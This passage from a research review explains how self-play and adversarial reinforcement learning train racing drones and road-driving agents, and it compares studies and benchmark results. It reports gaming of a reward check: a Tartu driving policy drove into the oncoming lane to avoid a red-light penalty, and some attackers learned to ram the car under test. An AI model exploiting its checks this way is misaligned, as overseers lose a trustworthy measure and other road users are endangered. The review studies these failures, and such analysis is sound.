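| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98%, 5.68 s | 94%, 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0%, 10.08 s |

Dense progress reward produced faster laps on the open courses but failed completely on courses with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues placed the obstacles so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, and the reward penalises flying away. In principle, a drone regains the lost points once it gets around the obstacle, so the best policy under this reward still completes the course. Drones probably fail to learn that policy because a drone that tries only the first part of the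 detour loses points without regaining them.

Sparse reward alone doesn't encourage much speed. A drone with no rival presumably always counts as leading, so it gets full points for each gate even if it flies slowly. When it races a rival, it has to arrive first to get full points, so it must fly faster as the rival improves.

In simulated races against the other three types, the drones trained in pairs with the sparse reward won 91.17% of the time on average. On courses without obstacles, they beat the drone trained alone with the dense reward in all 50 races on the figure-eight and 42 of 50 on the complex course. On the figure-eight, they won only 62% of races against the drone trained alone with the sparse reward and 66% against the one trained in a pair with the dense reward. The 91.17% average overstates their advantage in an ordinary race because it includes the courses with obstacles,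 which the dense-reward drones could not finish.

On top of the progress reward, that last drone got a bonus for gaining ground on its rival, in the same form as Sophy's. Even with the bonus, it often lost more races than the dense-reward drone that had trained alone, and it still could not handle obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the progress reward and the bonus, both dense, are hard to balance.

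The winning drones also slowed down once their rival had crashed. On the complex course, they averaged 5.9 m/s against an opponent that was still flying and 5.3 m/s after it crashed. Slowing down would be a mistake under a lap-time objective, but it made sense here because the drone would be first at every remaining gate anyway. In one real race, the leader flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame, although the reward has no term for blocking.

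The sparse competitive policy kept part of its advantage on real drones. On the figure-eight, its average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.76 m/s for the dense-reward policy trained alone, and it crashed less. It was also the only policy to complete the figure-eight with obstacles. On the complex course, it won two of three races against the dense-reward policy, and the third was a draw after a collision.

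Across all opponents on the real figure-eight, however, the two policies had the same average win rate. The sparse competitive policy drew all three of its races against the drone trained with the overtaking bonus, which had transferred badly and flew erratically. The sparse policy crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start of a race, when both drones were rushing into the central gate. Each pairing raced only three times, so the ranking is uncertain, but the crashes show that the policy, which had trained with one partner, coped badly with a rival that flew in ways its partner never had.

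### A league of opponents and a human champion

The standard remedy is to train against more varied opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a league, a pool of saved policies from which the learner's opponents come. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents were earlier versions of the learner, with recent versions more likely. Otherwise they came from 20 fixed policies, four trained alone for pure speed and 16 taken from a group of drones that had learned together.

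Geles and colleagues use a dense reward, which complicates the case for sparse rewards. It mainly rewards progress towards the next gate, with a small bonus for race position and penalties for collisions, fast rotation and coming too close to another drone. At the drones' typical speed of 15 m/s, progress earns about 15 points a second. In a race of four, the leader's position bonus is 0.5 points a second and the last drone's is 0.125. Geles and colleagues also kept the opponents invisible and harmless at first, so that the learner could master flying alone before it had to deal with other drones. Either choice may explain why a combination that failed for Pasumarti and colleagues worked here.

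Geles and colleagues compared the training methods in 64,000 simulated races of four drones each. Policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds, and the most first places, but they failed to finish most races. League-trained policies averaged 4.96 seconds and finished more races than policies trained by any other method. Training alone works best if only first place counts, as Geles and colleagues acknowledge, but league training does better under any scoring that rewards finishing.

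In further tests, each policy raced copies of itself in groups of up to eight. League-trained policies crashed in 23.30% of cases on average, and policies trained alone crashed in 77.99%. The policies trained alone had no information about other drones, so they flew identical lines into the first gate and collided there. Part of the difference therefore comes from having information about opponents rather than from league training.

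The drones that had learned together are a more useful comparison because they could see one another. They almost never collided when they raced as a group, because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When one of these policies raced copies of itself, race completion dropped to about 60%, because it had learned only one part of the group's arrangement. In races with four drones, fictitious self-play, which here meant training only against the learner's own past versions, did as well as the league. The league did better in larger groups, but even its policies completed only 56% of the race with eight drones.

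The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. Completion in the table is the average share of a three-lap race flown before a crash or the finish.

| Format | Races | League policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

The league policy finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race. The exception was a race in which two of the autonomous drones collided and he took second place. His drone made contact with an autonomous one in mid-air once, in a one-against-one race, and never in the larger races.

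Geles and colleagues conclude that the learned policies keep a steady safety margin, while a human who falls behind takes more risks. Schaepper's own account supports the claim about human risk-taking. The evidence for safety around people is weaker than the title suggests, because it comes from nine races against one pilot, who was usually behind. A drone that leads from the start seldom has to avoid the human, a criticism Geles and colleagues themselves make of earlier one-against-one races. The autonomous drones also received every competitor's position from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew using a camera view.

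### From drones to cars, and from tracks to roads

The benefit of practising near other vehicles probably carries over to cars, because it doesn't depend on flight and Steiner and colleagues found it in wheeled vehicles. The need for varied opponents probably carries over too. Sophy hit humans who braked early, and the paired drones crashed into a rival that flew erratically, because in both cases the agent had learned to expect competent opponents. A road driver trained by self-play could make the same mistake.

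The argument for sparse rewards is less likely to transfer to road cars. It rests largely on courses where a racer must first move away from the next gate to reach it, and a car on a mapped road usually has a route planner to handle such detours. Pasumarti and colleagues accept that planning a path first would handle static obstacles, though not moving ones. Cars also can't pass above one another, and few roads have motion-capture cameras. The F1TENTH car's ten laser distance readings and the camera view used by Lee and colleagues are closer to what a real car could measure.

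Driving on a road has a different objective from racing on a track. Racing drivers travel in the same direction on a circuit they have learned, and each gains a place when another loses one. Road users cross, merge and turn, and most lose nothing when someone else arrives first. A road driver rewarded for race position would learn to block merging cars, which is bad driving even though blocking is a good tactic in a race.

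Etiquette is also a problem for road driving, and a harder one than in racing. Stewards accept some contact between racing cars, but on a road almost any contact is a failure, and responsibility for it still depends on context. Penalising Sophy for every collision made it timid at Sarthe. A road-driving agent trained that way might wait indefinitely for a gap at a junction, and no test driver or committee could check its behaviour at every junction before release.

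## Road drivers trained against copies of themselves

Most road users aren't trying to beat one another, so a road driver needs to practise in traffic where everyone is just trying to get somewhere. In self-play, copies of the learning agent drive the other cars. Each car has its own destination and maximises its own reward, and none gains from another's crash. They still conflict because two cars can't use the same stretch of road at the same moment. When two cars reach a merge together, one has to wait, which reduces its reward. The game is general-sum and doesn't need a designated adversary.

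In a small-scale study, *Towards Learning Multi-Agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2019) trained simulated cars to merge on or off a busy road. Tang kept adding newly trained policies to the pool that drove the surrounding traffic, and the share of successful merges rose from 63% to 98%.

### One network for every driver

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to whole road networks. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each world. It generates 42 years of driving per hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days.

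A single network with six million parameters controls every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It chooses each one's action separately, based on what that road user can observe. If car A cuts in front of car B and B has to brake hard, the network learns from A's gain to cut in more often when in A's position, and from B's loss to be more careful when in B's. Training never adds the two rewards together, so the cars are not trained as a team even though they share a network.

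Gigaflow uses eight synthetic maps, which have 136 km of lanes in total, and randomly stretches and flips them. It places road users at random and gives them random destinations. It uses no scripted scenarios or recordings of human driving. Each road user observes its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their destinations.

A road user earns reward for reaching its destination and for keeping to the centre and direction of its lane. It loses reward for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for harsh or jerky driving. Gigaflow draws the weights on these terms at random for each road user and gives them to the network as an input. A driver with a low weight on red lights learns to run them when that saves time. Some drivers are cautious, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. The input doesn't include the neighbours' weights, so each driver has to cope with others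 whose priorities it can't observe. People can get a particular style of driver without retraining by choosing its weights.

Gigaflow's road users differ less in other ways. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a later self-play system, points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars. SHRED gives each type of road user its own equations, rewards and way of choosing destinations.

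Gigaflow also addresses the rarity problem by filtering its training data. As the drivers improve, most of the data comes from uneventful driving, from which the network has little left to learn. The training algorithm therefore compares the result of each action with the network's prediction and discards the data where the two nearly match, which can be up to 80% of the total. Surprising moments can then make up as much as five times their original share of the data. This method needs no adversary, but it can only select from situations that the copies get into by themselves.

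Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, counted over all road users, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another, but only those on the right got past. After 100 billion, they merged reliably from every lane. In another test, road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, and every car got through reliably only after a trillion steps.

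### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy, with no further training, on three benchmarks: CARLA, the nuPlan benchmark of scenes recorded in real traffic, and Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The policy beat the best earlier agent on each, even though researchers had trained or designed that agent specifically for that benchmark.

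The other cars in these tests were not copies of the policy. In nuPlan and Waymax, they followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. The policy's developers examined every collision and blamed the policy for none of the 15 in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Of the 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes, they judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, an IDM car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way. These are the developers' own judgements, but they published videos of the failures.

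The best-known result comes from a different test, in which the Gigaflow policy drove every car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights to put safety first and reduced the random noise in the cars' movements. The cars then averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, but those drivers share the road with strangers rather than only with careful copies of themselves, as the Gigaflow cars did.

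The Waymax results give a rough idea of how much that matters. Each scene covers less than 100 m, so all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 km, approximately, which is over three thousand times the rate of incidents among copies. The comparison is crude because five is a small number, and errors in the recorded data and strange behaviour by the IDM cars contributed to those crashes. Still, you can't tell much about how a driver will do among other drivers from its record among its own copies.

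### Conventions that only the copies share

The hypothetical merge from the start of the report shows how copies can drive well with one another and badly with anyone else. In that merge, yielding scores 8, going while the other car yields scores 10, and a crash scores −100. If self-play settles on the convention that the car on the left goes first, the copies never crash, and each averages 9 over many merges. They would do equally well if the car on the right went first, and chance events early in training may determine which convention they learn.

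Suppose a car trained with the first convention meets a driver who follows the second. When the trained car is on the left, both go and crash. When it is on the right, both yield and score 8. The trained car's average falls from 9 to −46. Tests against copies would not reveal this weakness. More training against copies would not fix it, because each convention is a Nash equilibrium, so no copy gains by breaking it.

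Gigaflow's random reward weights give some protection. If some drivers are penalized little for crashing and go regardless, a car can't rely on the convention. Once more than 1 in 55 drivers behave like this in the merge, a car does better to wait and see whether the other one slows down than to go first. But the weights only change how much each reward term counts for a driver. If no term concerns priority, the population may contain no driver that expects to have priority.

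### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found a very similar convention. They hope to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they built a system similar to Gigaflow and trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They also randomised the reward weights. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they did not want the car to stop at every yield sign, so the reward includes no penalty for crossing a stop or yield line.

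To test which car gives way, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes at junctions and roundabouts. In each, one copy drove along the main road while another came up to a stop line on a side road. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies reliably settled who went first, apparently without using the stop lines. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake when it pulled out. The researchers did not test the policy with human drivers.

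They checked several other rules by watching the policy drive through constructed scenes:

| Rule | How often the policy followed it |
|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | 127 of 128 scenes, although it moved over for left turns only 1–3 seconds before turning |
| Give way when joining from a side road | 41% of scenes |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 39% of scenes |
| Give way to a pedestrian already on the crossing | 85% of scenes, usually by passing behind them |

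The rules that emerged most reliably are the ones that serve the car's own reward. Turning from the wrong lane or driving at a pedestrian in the road risks a collision. Stopping for someone on the pavement mostly benefits that person, and the reward has no term for it.

The random weights produced different kinds of driver. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include at least one such car. The other car's weight made little difference, and Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver has limited ability to prevent a crash.

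On the benchmarks, their policies did much worse than Gigaflow's. The table gives the results for the better of their two networks, a Transformer.

| Test | Tartu Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, out of 100 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, share of route completed | 84% | 97% |
| Waymax, collision rate | 2.20% | 0.43% |

The CARLA driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions, and two kinds of infraction were especially common. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 16% involved reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. The training simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car pulled into the oncoming lane and drove around the line, avoiding the penalty.

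The other 84% were less alarming, because the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. That was allowed in training, but CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction by then. Most of the violations therefore occurred because training and CARLA defined running a red light differently. This doesn't explain why Gigaflow had almost none, since Sisask and colleagues believe that its traffic lights and penalties worked in much the same way.

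The stop-sign violations were similarly mixed. Of the 117 violations, 62% happened when no other vehicle was present or the car did not need to react to one. The policy had learned to avoid cars, so it kept going when the junction was empty. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Some failures seem to come from training only with copies. The policy would pull out to pass a vehicle while one of CARLA's cars was coming towards it. Both would brake in time, and then neither would move. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on cooperation from other vehicles. If both cars had been copies, one would probably have learned to back down, but CARLA's cars follow fixed rules and had not learned to do this.

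None of this shows that Gigaflow's results were wrong, because the Tartu networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's, and the Transformer trained on 57 years of driving compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, which probably helped it on the CARLA benchmark.

### One learning car among ordinary traffic

Simulating so many learning drivers would be hard to justify if the ego learned just as well from ordinary traffic. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car business, describes a system that can train with either. By default, only the ego learns. The simulator starts from scenes recorded for nuPlan, and the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow simple rules, mostly IDM. In the self-play setup, the policy being trained also drives some of the surrounding cars.

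Self-play helped only slightly on the nuPlan benchmark, where the default setup already scored very well without it. In the benchmark's reactive tests, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls most of the other vehicles, while in non-reactive tests, all other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Set of nuPlan scenes | Non-reactive score | Reactive score |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 95.16 | 94.25 |
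| Test14-hard | 89.97 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | 94.50 | 95.00 |

Gigaflow scored 93.80 on the reactive Val14 test, slightly less than the Xiaomi policy, which trained among ordinary traffic. The Xiaomi policy had an advantage because it trained on scenes from nuPlan, the benchmark's dataset, while Gigaflow never trained on that data. Still, the Xiaomi policy's score shows that a driver can reach this level without self-play.

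*DriveZero* attributes the small benefit to the benchmark. Cars that follow IDM don't negotiate, so skill at negotiating earns no extra points. The Xiaomi team uses the self-play setup for its real-world driving because it expects policy-controlled cars to interact more naturally than recorded or rule-based ones. They may, but a test in which most of the other cars follow IDM can't confirm it. The default policy had also trained among IDM cars, so it had practised with opponents much like those in the reactive test.

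### Half an hour of human driving

The most direct way to test whether self-play drivers fit in with people would be to put them on the road with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead used recordings of 10,000 nine-second Waymo scenes that they had kept out of training. The policy controlled one car, and everyone else repeated what they had done in the recording. They call this the human-replay test.

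Cornelisse and colleagues deliberately used a simple self-play reward. A car got 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Many ways of driving can score equally well under this reward, and nothing in it favours the way people drive. They note that self-play has previously produced private conventions in the card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy.

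To steer the cars towards human conventions, they first trained a second network, the anchor, to imitate human drivers. It learned from 200 recorded scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They then froze the anchor and ran self-play with an extra penalty for driving unlike it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

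Training minimizes this total. The first part is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. In the second, τ is the anchor, π is the policy with parameters θ, and o is an observation that the policy encounters while driving. The KL divergence D compares the probabilities that the two networks give to each action. It is zero if they agree and grows as the policy gives less probability to actions that are likely under the anchor. If the anchor yields at a certain merge 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.19 for a policy that yields half the time and 1.91 for one that yields only 5% of the time. The weight λ was small, at 0.075, which may be enough because the penalty mostly serves to select between conventions that earn similar rewards.

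By itself, the anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes in the human-replay test. It was useful as a guide to human habits, and the policy learned to drive safely through self-play.

The table compares policies trained with different amounts of human driving data. The last row shows SMART, a model that learned only by imitation. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

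| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Human replay: all collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

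Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half of SMART's rate. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Total collisions fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, because collisions that did not count as the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The car also left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed safely hardly changed. The anchored policy drives more slowly, which probably explains some of the extra collisions. A recorded car can't brake for it and may hit it from behind, which does not count as the policy's fault. A real driver would often have braked, so some of these collisions may happen only because of the test setup.

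Speed also complicates the claim about conventions. The policy without human data finished a scene in 38 steps on average, while the anchored one took 64. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Cornelisse and colleagues used, a car earns 0.68 points for arriving after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. The bare reward therefore encourages a car to hurry regardless of who else is on the road. Much of the improvement may have come from correcting this haste rather than from teaching the car who goes first. A self-play policy trained without human data but penalized for harsh or fast driving would be a useful control.

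In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, where conventions should matter most, the at-fault rate was 4.9% without human data and 2.6% with 30 minutes of it. The rate fell by nearly half in these scenes, compared with two-thirds across all scenes. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since recorded cars sometimes cut in and left almost no room to react.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly against recorded traffic, with only one car learning. These agents had an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3% in the human-replay test, lower than any self-play policy in the table, but the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies of them drove together. Each kind of agent therefore did best in the kind of traffic it had trained in. An agent trained against recordings never learns that other cars respond to it, and this doesn't hurt its score in the human-replay test, where the other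 cars don't respond either. *DriveZero* identifies the same limitation in nuPlan.

### A larger model as the reference

*SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same problem. Its self-play agents also receive a signal that favours human-like driving, but from a large model of human traffic, which represents movements as a series of discrete tokens, much as a language model represents text. *SPACeR* claims to be the first self-play method of this kind that is competitive with leading imitation methods.

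*SPACeR*'s reference model was a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo set of 500,000 scenes, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. A better model of people should give better guidance, particularly in situations that half an hour of driving is unlikely to include. But running the model at every step takes a lot of computation, and *SPACeR* trained its agents on 1 billion steps, compared with 20 billion for Cornelisse and colleagues. Pedestrians and cyclists in *SPACeR* also repeated recorded movements during training, which makes it harder to tell how much the agents learned from the reference model and how much from the recorded people around them.

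Both methods make the copies drive more like people, but each learning car still trains with others that are learning the same habits. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest sometimes letting the anchor drive the other cars, so that the policy trains with a partner that has not adapted to it. They also suggest a final stage of training on difficult human driving, in which the other road users do not respond to the policy. Another option is to reward some agents in self-play for finding situations the driver handles badly.

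## Opponents rewarded for finding situations the driver can learn from

The simplest such reward goes to the other cars whenever the ego crashes. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated two-lane road. A single car trained this way made the ego fail in 98% of 1,000 test episodes, but it failed just as often itself, because it had learned to ram the ego.

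Crashes like these are useless to an engineer, because no sensible change to the ego would prevent them. The ego can't learn much from them either, because it gets the same penalty whatever it does. It learns little even from an avoidable attack if the attack never changes, as with the circling adversary in PAIN. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that give the adversary more for an avoidable crash than for an unavoidable one.

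### Attackers with journeys of their own

Wachi's system, the Failure-Scenario Maker, gives each surrounding car a personal reward as well:

$$r_i^t = \hat{r}_i^t + \alpha\, \bar{r}_i^t$$

Here r̂ is car i's personal reward at step t, earned for staying near the centre of the road and travelling fast. Its share of the reward for making the ego fail is r̄, and α sets how much r̄ counts. A car that rams the ego loses the personal reward it would have earned on the rest of its journey. Ma and colleagues' bonus for weak disturbances also rewarded restraint, but an attacker could earn it without driving anywhere.

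Wachi tested the system in AirSim, a 3D simulator from Microsoft. The ego car followed fixed rules, tracking a path that a person had demonstrated and moving away from any car that came too close. The attackers tried to make it crash or arrive very late. The table shows the results with one surrounding car.

| What the surrounding car learned from | Ego failed | Other car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
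| Reward for the ego's failure only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the failure reward spread over the episode | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| The same, plus a check on which cars caused the failure | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| The same, plus separate memories for failures and successes | 78.1% | 2.8% |

Adding the personal reward stopped the ramming but also nearly stopped the attacks. The ego rarely failed, and the attacker received the failure reward only at the end of an episode, so it had little to learn from. Wachi's main remedy was to divide that reward among the steps of the episode, with more for steps when the attacker was close to the ego. The check on causes re-runs the episode with fewer surrounding cars to see which of them can make the ego fail. With only one surrounding car, no other could have caused the failure, so the check should have made little difference. The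 rise from 42.3% to 65.6% may therefore be due to chance variation in training.

In one failure, the ego vehicle hit a rock, although the attacker touched nothing. The attacker had probably come close enough to trigger the ego vehicle's distance-keeping rule, which then steered it off the road, a flaw that an engineer could fix.

The personal reward encourages the attacker to protect itself, but it doesn't depend on whether the ego could have escaped. A car that forces the ego off the road and drives on keeps its personal reward even if no driver could have stayed on. The designer also has to choose α. The main culprit's shares add up to 1, so α is roughly the most personal reward a car will give up to cause a failure. If α is too high, ramming the ego becomes worthwhile again. Wachi did not repair the ego and retest it, so the experiment shows that the search finds failures but leaves open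 whether fixing them makes the driver safer.

A later system turns the balance between the two rewards into a difficulty setting. Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, reward each surrounding car for its own driving and for the ego's results:

$$R_i = (1 - K(d))\,(1-|\lambda|)\,R_i^{\text{own}} + K(d)\,\lambda\,R^{\text{ego}}$$

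(The formula leaves out a small minimum that they set for both weights on λ.) At λ = 1 the cars help the ego, at 0 they look after themselves, and at −1 they hinder it. Training adjusts λ to how well the ego is doing. The factor K(d) is 1 when a car is right next to the ego and falls towards 0 with distance, so only nearby cars take much account of the ego. Abouelazm and colleagues report that egos trained in this traffic earned more reward than egos trained in rule-based traffic. A drawback of the distance factor is that, at λ = −1, a car beside the ego earns almost nothing for its own driving, so the cars best placed to hit the ego lose the least reward by doing so.

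### Regret: comparing the ego with a second learner

One way to find out whether a crash was avoidable is to put another driver in the same situation. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, do this with a method called PAIRED, which trains three networks. One is the ego, and another is a second learner with the same task. The third is an adversary that designs the environment they both face. The adversary earns the ego's regret, here the gap between the two learners' results:

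$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\pi_{\text{second}}) - U_\theta(\pi_{\text{ego}})$$

θ describes the environment and U is the total discounted reward in it. The second learner shares the adversary's reward, and the ego receives the negative of it. Since the ego can't affect the second learner's result, it can reduce its regret only by doing better itself.

Suppose the adversary designs cut-ins for a brisk ego that crashes in all of them, while the second learner has been practising. With invented numbers:

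| Other car's move | Ego | Second learner | Zero-sum adversary earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Gentle cut-in | −100 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Sharp cut-in | −100 | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| Cut-in that nobody could survive | −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 |

A zero-sum adversary earns the same from all three cut-ins. An adversary rewarded for regret earns nothing from the unavoidable one and the most from the gentle one, where the second learner loses less time. It therefore earns the most from the easiest situation that the ego still fails, so the situations get harder as the ego improves. This requires a reward that distinguishes an easy success from a hard one.

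True regret compares the ego with the best possible policy, which is unknown, so PAIRED uses a second learner as a stand-in. If the second learner can't handle a situation either, PAIRED treats the situation as impossible. Luck can also make the regret estimate too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues take the second learner's best result over several attempts and subtract the ego's average. Suppose both drivers skid on ice and crash half the time, scoring −100 for a crash and 10 otherwise. The second learner's best result will probably be 10, while the ego's average is −45. The adversary then receives a reward of 55 even though the two drivers are equally good.

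Dennis and colleagues prove that the ego's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret at a Nash equilibrium, assuming the adversary and second learner give their best joint response. They note that multi-agent training may not converge.

PAIRED was tested on tasks other than driving. In one, the adversary placed walls in a maze, and the learners had to reach a goal while seeing only nearby squares. Under the zero-sum method, which rewarded the adversary for the ego's failure, the adversary walled off the goal. PAIRED's mazes became longer but stayed solvable. On a hand-built labyrinth new to all the agents, egos trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for the zero-sum method and none for training on random mazes. On another hard maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

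The other experiment was closer to Pinto and colleagues' work. The adversary twisted the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the adversary's maximum strength rose during training until it matched the robot's. At full strength, the zero-sum adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary could have done the same but would have received no reward for it, and the robot trained against it kept learning.

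### Regret in driving

*MAESTRO* (2023) extends the idea to games by choosing an opponent and an environment together. It keeps a population of opponents, estimates the ego's regret for each pairing, and replays those with high regret. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies similar methods to road scenes, so that the ego trains on the simplest scenes it cannot yet handle.

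At a larger scale, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, select recorded Waymo scenes for self-play instead of using an adversary. They reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier and in 77% less time than with random selection. Tracking which scenes were useful took about 1% of the training time.

Many systems of this kind have no second learner. They estimate regret from the ego's own prediction errors, such as how far its rewards differ from what its network predicted. In driving, most of the reward comes from rare events such as a collision or reaching the goal, which makes these estimates noisy. Koprulu and colleagues therefore also use a simpler measure called learnability:

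$$\text{Learnability} = p\,(1-p)$$

Here p is the share of cars in a scene that reach their goals. Learnability is 0 when all or none of them succeed, and it peaks at 0.25 when half do. So a scene where every car is bound to fail gets no priority. But if half the cars start in positions from which they can't reach their goals and the others always succeed, p stays at one half and the scene keeps top priority, although the driver has nothing left to learn from it.

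### Scenarios that their author must solve

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, test solvability by making the attacker drive its own scenario. A network called the teacher controls a few cars in a traffic scene, and a student controls the rest. The teacher also drives every car from the same starting positions, to show that the crash was avoidable. Its reward is

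$$R_T = C(\text{student's cars}) - C(\text{all cars, teacher driving}) + \beta\,(\text{realism of both runs})$$

C is the expected number of cars that collide. If a teacher's car hits a student's car, the first term is 1. If the teacher can avoid the crash when it drives both cars, the second term is 0 and the teacher's reward is 1. If it can't, the second term is 2 because both cars collide, and the reward is −1, which is worse for the teacher than no crash.

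Realism measures how close a run stays to what people did in the recorded scene, and β is its weight. The student loses a point for each of its cars that collides and gains reward for realism. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the student fails a reasonably realistic, solvable scenario only if every solution is much less realistic than the crash.

The teacher could exploit its reward by swerving at the student's car in one run and driving normally in the other. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues make the attacking cars repeat the same movements in both runs. They also split the teacher into an attacker and a demonstrator. The demonstrator has the same kind of network as the student, so in principle the student can learn to do anything the demonstrator can.

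They trained on more than 1,000 recorded highway scenes, then tested on ordinary highway driving and on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous scenes with cut-ins, hard braking and stopped cars.

| Training method | Collisions, ordinary highway | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 1.88% | 40.41% |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 0.37% | 26.69% |
| Ordinary self-play | 0.99% | 13.65% |
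| Adversarial changes to recorded scenes | 1.42% | 12.65% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 0.00% | 8.16% |

Asymmetric self-play led the adversarial method by 4.5 percentage points in dangerous scenes, which may be only about five scenes. But it also had the fewest collisions in ordinary driving, where the adversarial method had more than some non-adversarial methods.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the teacher's reward, which gives the most direct evidence about unavoidable crashes in any of these driving experiments:

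| Version of asymmetric self-play | Collisions, ordinary highway | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00% | 8.78% |
| Without the solvability term | 1.75% | 2.14% |
| Without the two rules against cheating | 0.29% | 1.3% |
| Without the realism term | 2.33% | 18.62% |

The complete version scores 8.78% here and 8.16% in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. The student trained without the solvability term did far better in the dangerous scenes. But it had become so cautious that it made extreme evasive manoeuvres in normal traffic, where it collided more. A developer who looked only at dangerous scenes would have picked the wrong driver. Removing the rules against cheating had a similar but smaller effect, because the teacher then overestimated how solvable its scenarios were.

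In another test, the teacher's reward kept rising when the student was frozen, because the teacher could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. When the student was learning too, the teacher's reward stayed level while the student continued to improve. A flat reward for the teacher therefore doesn't mean that training has stalled.

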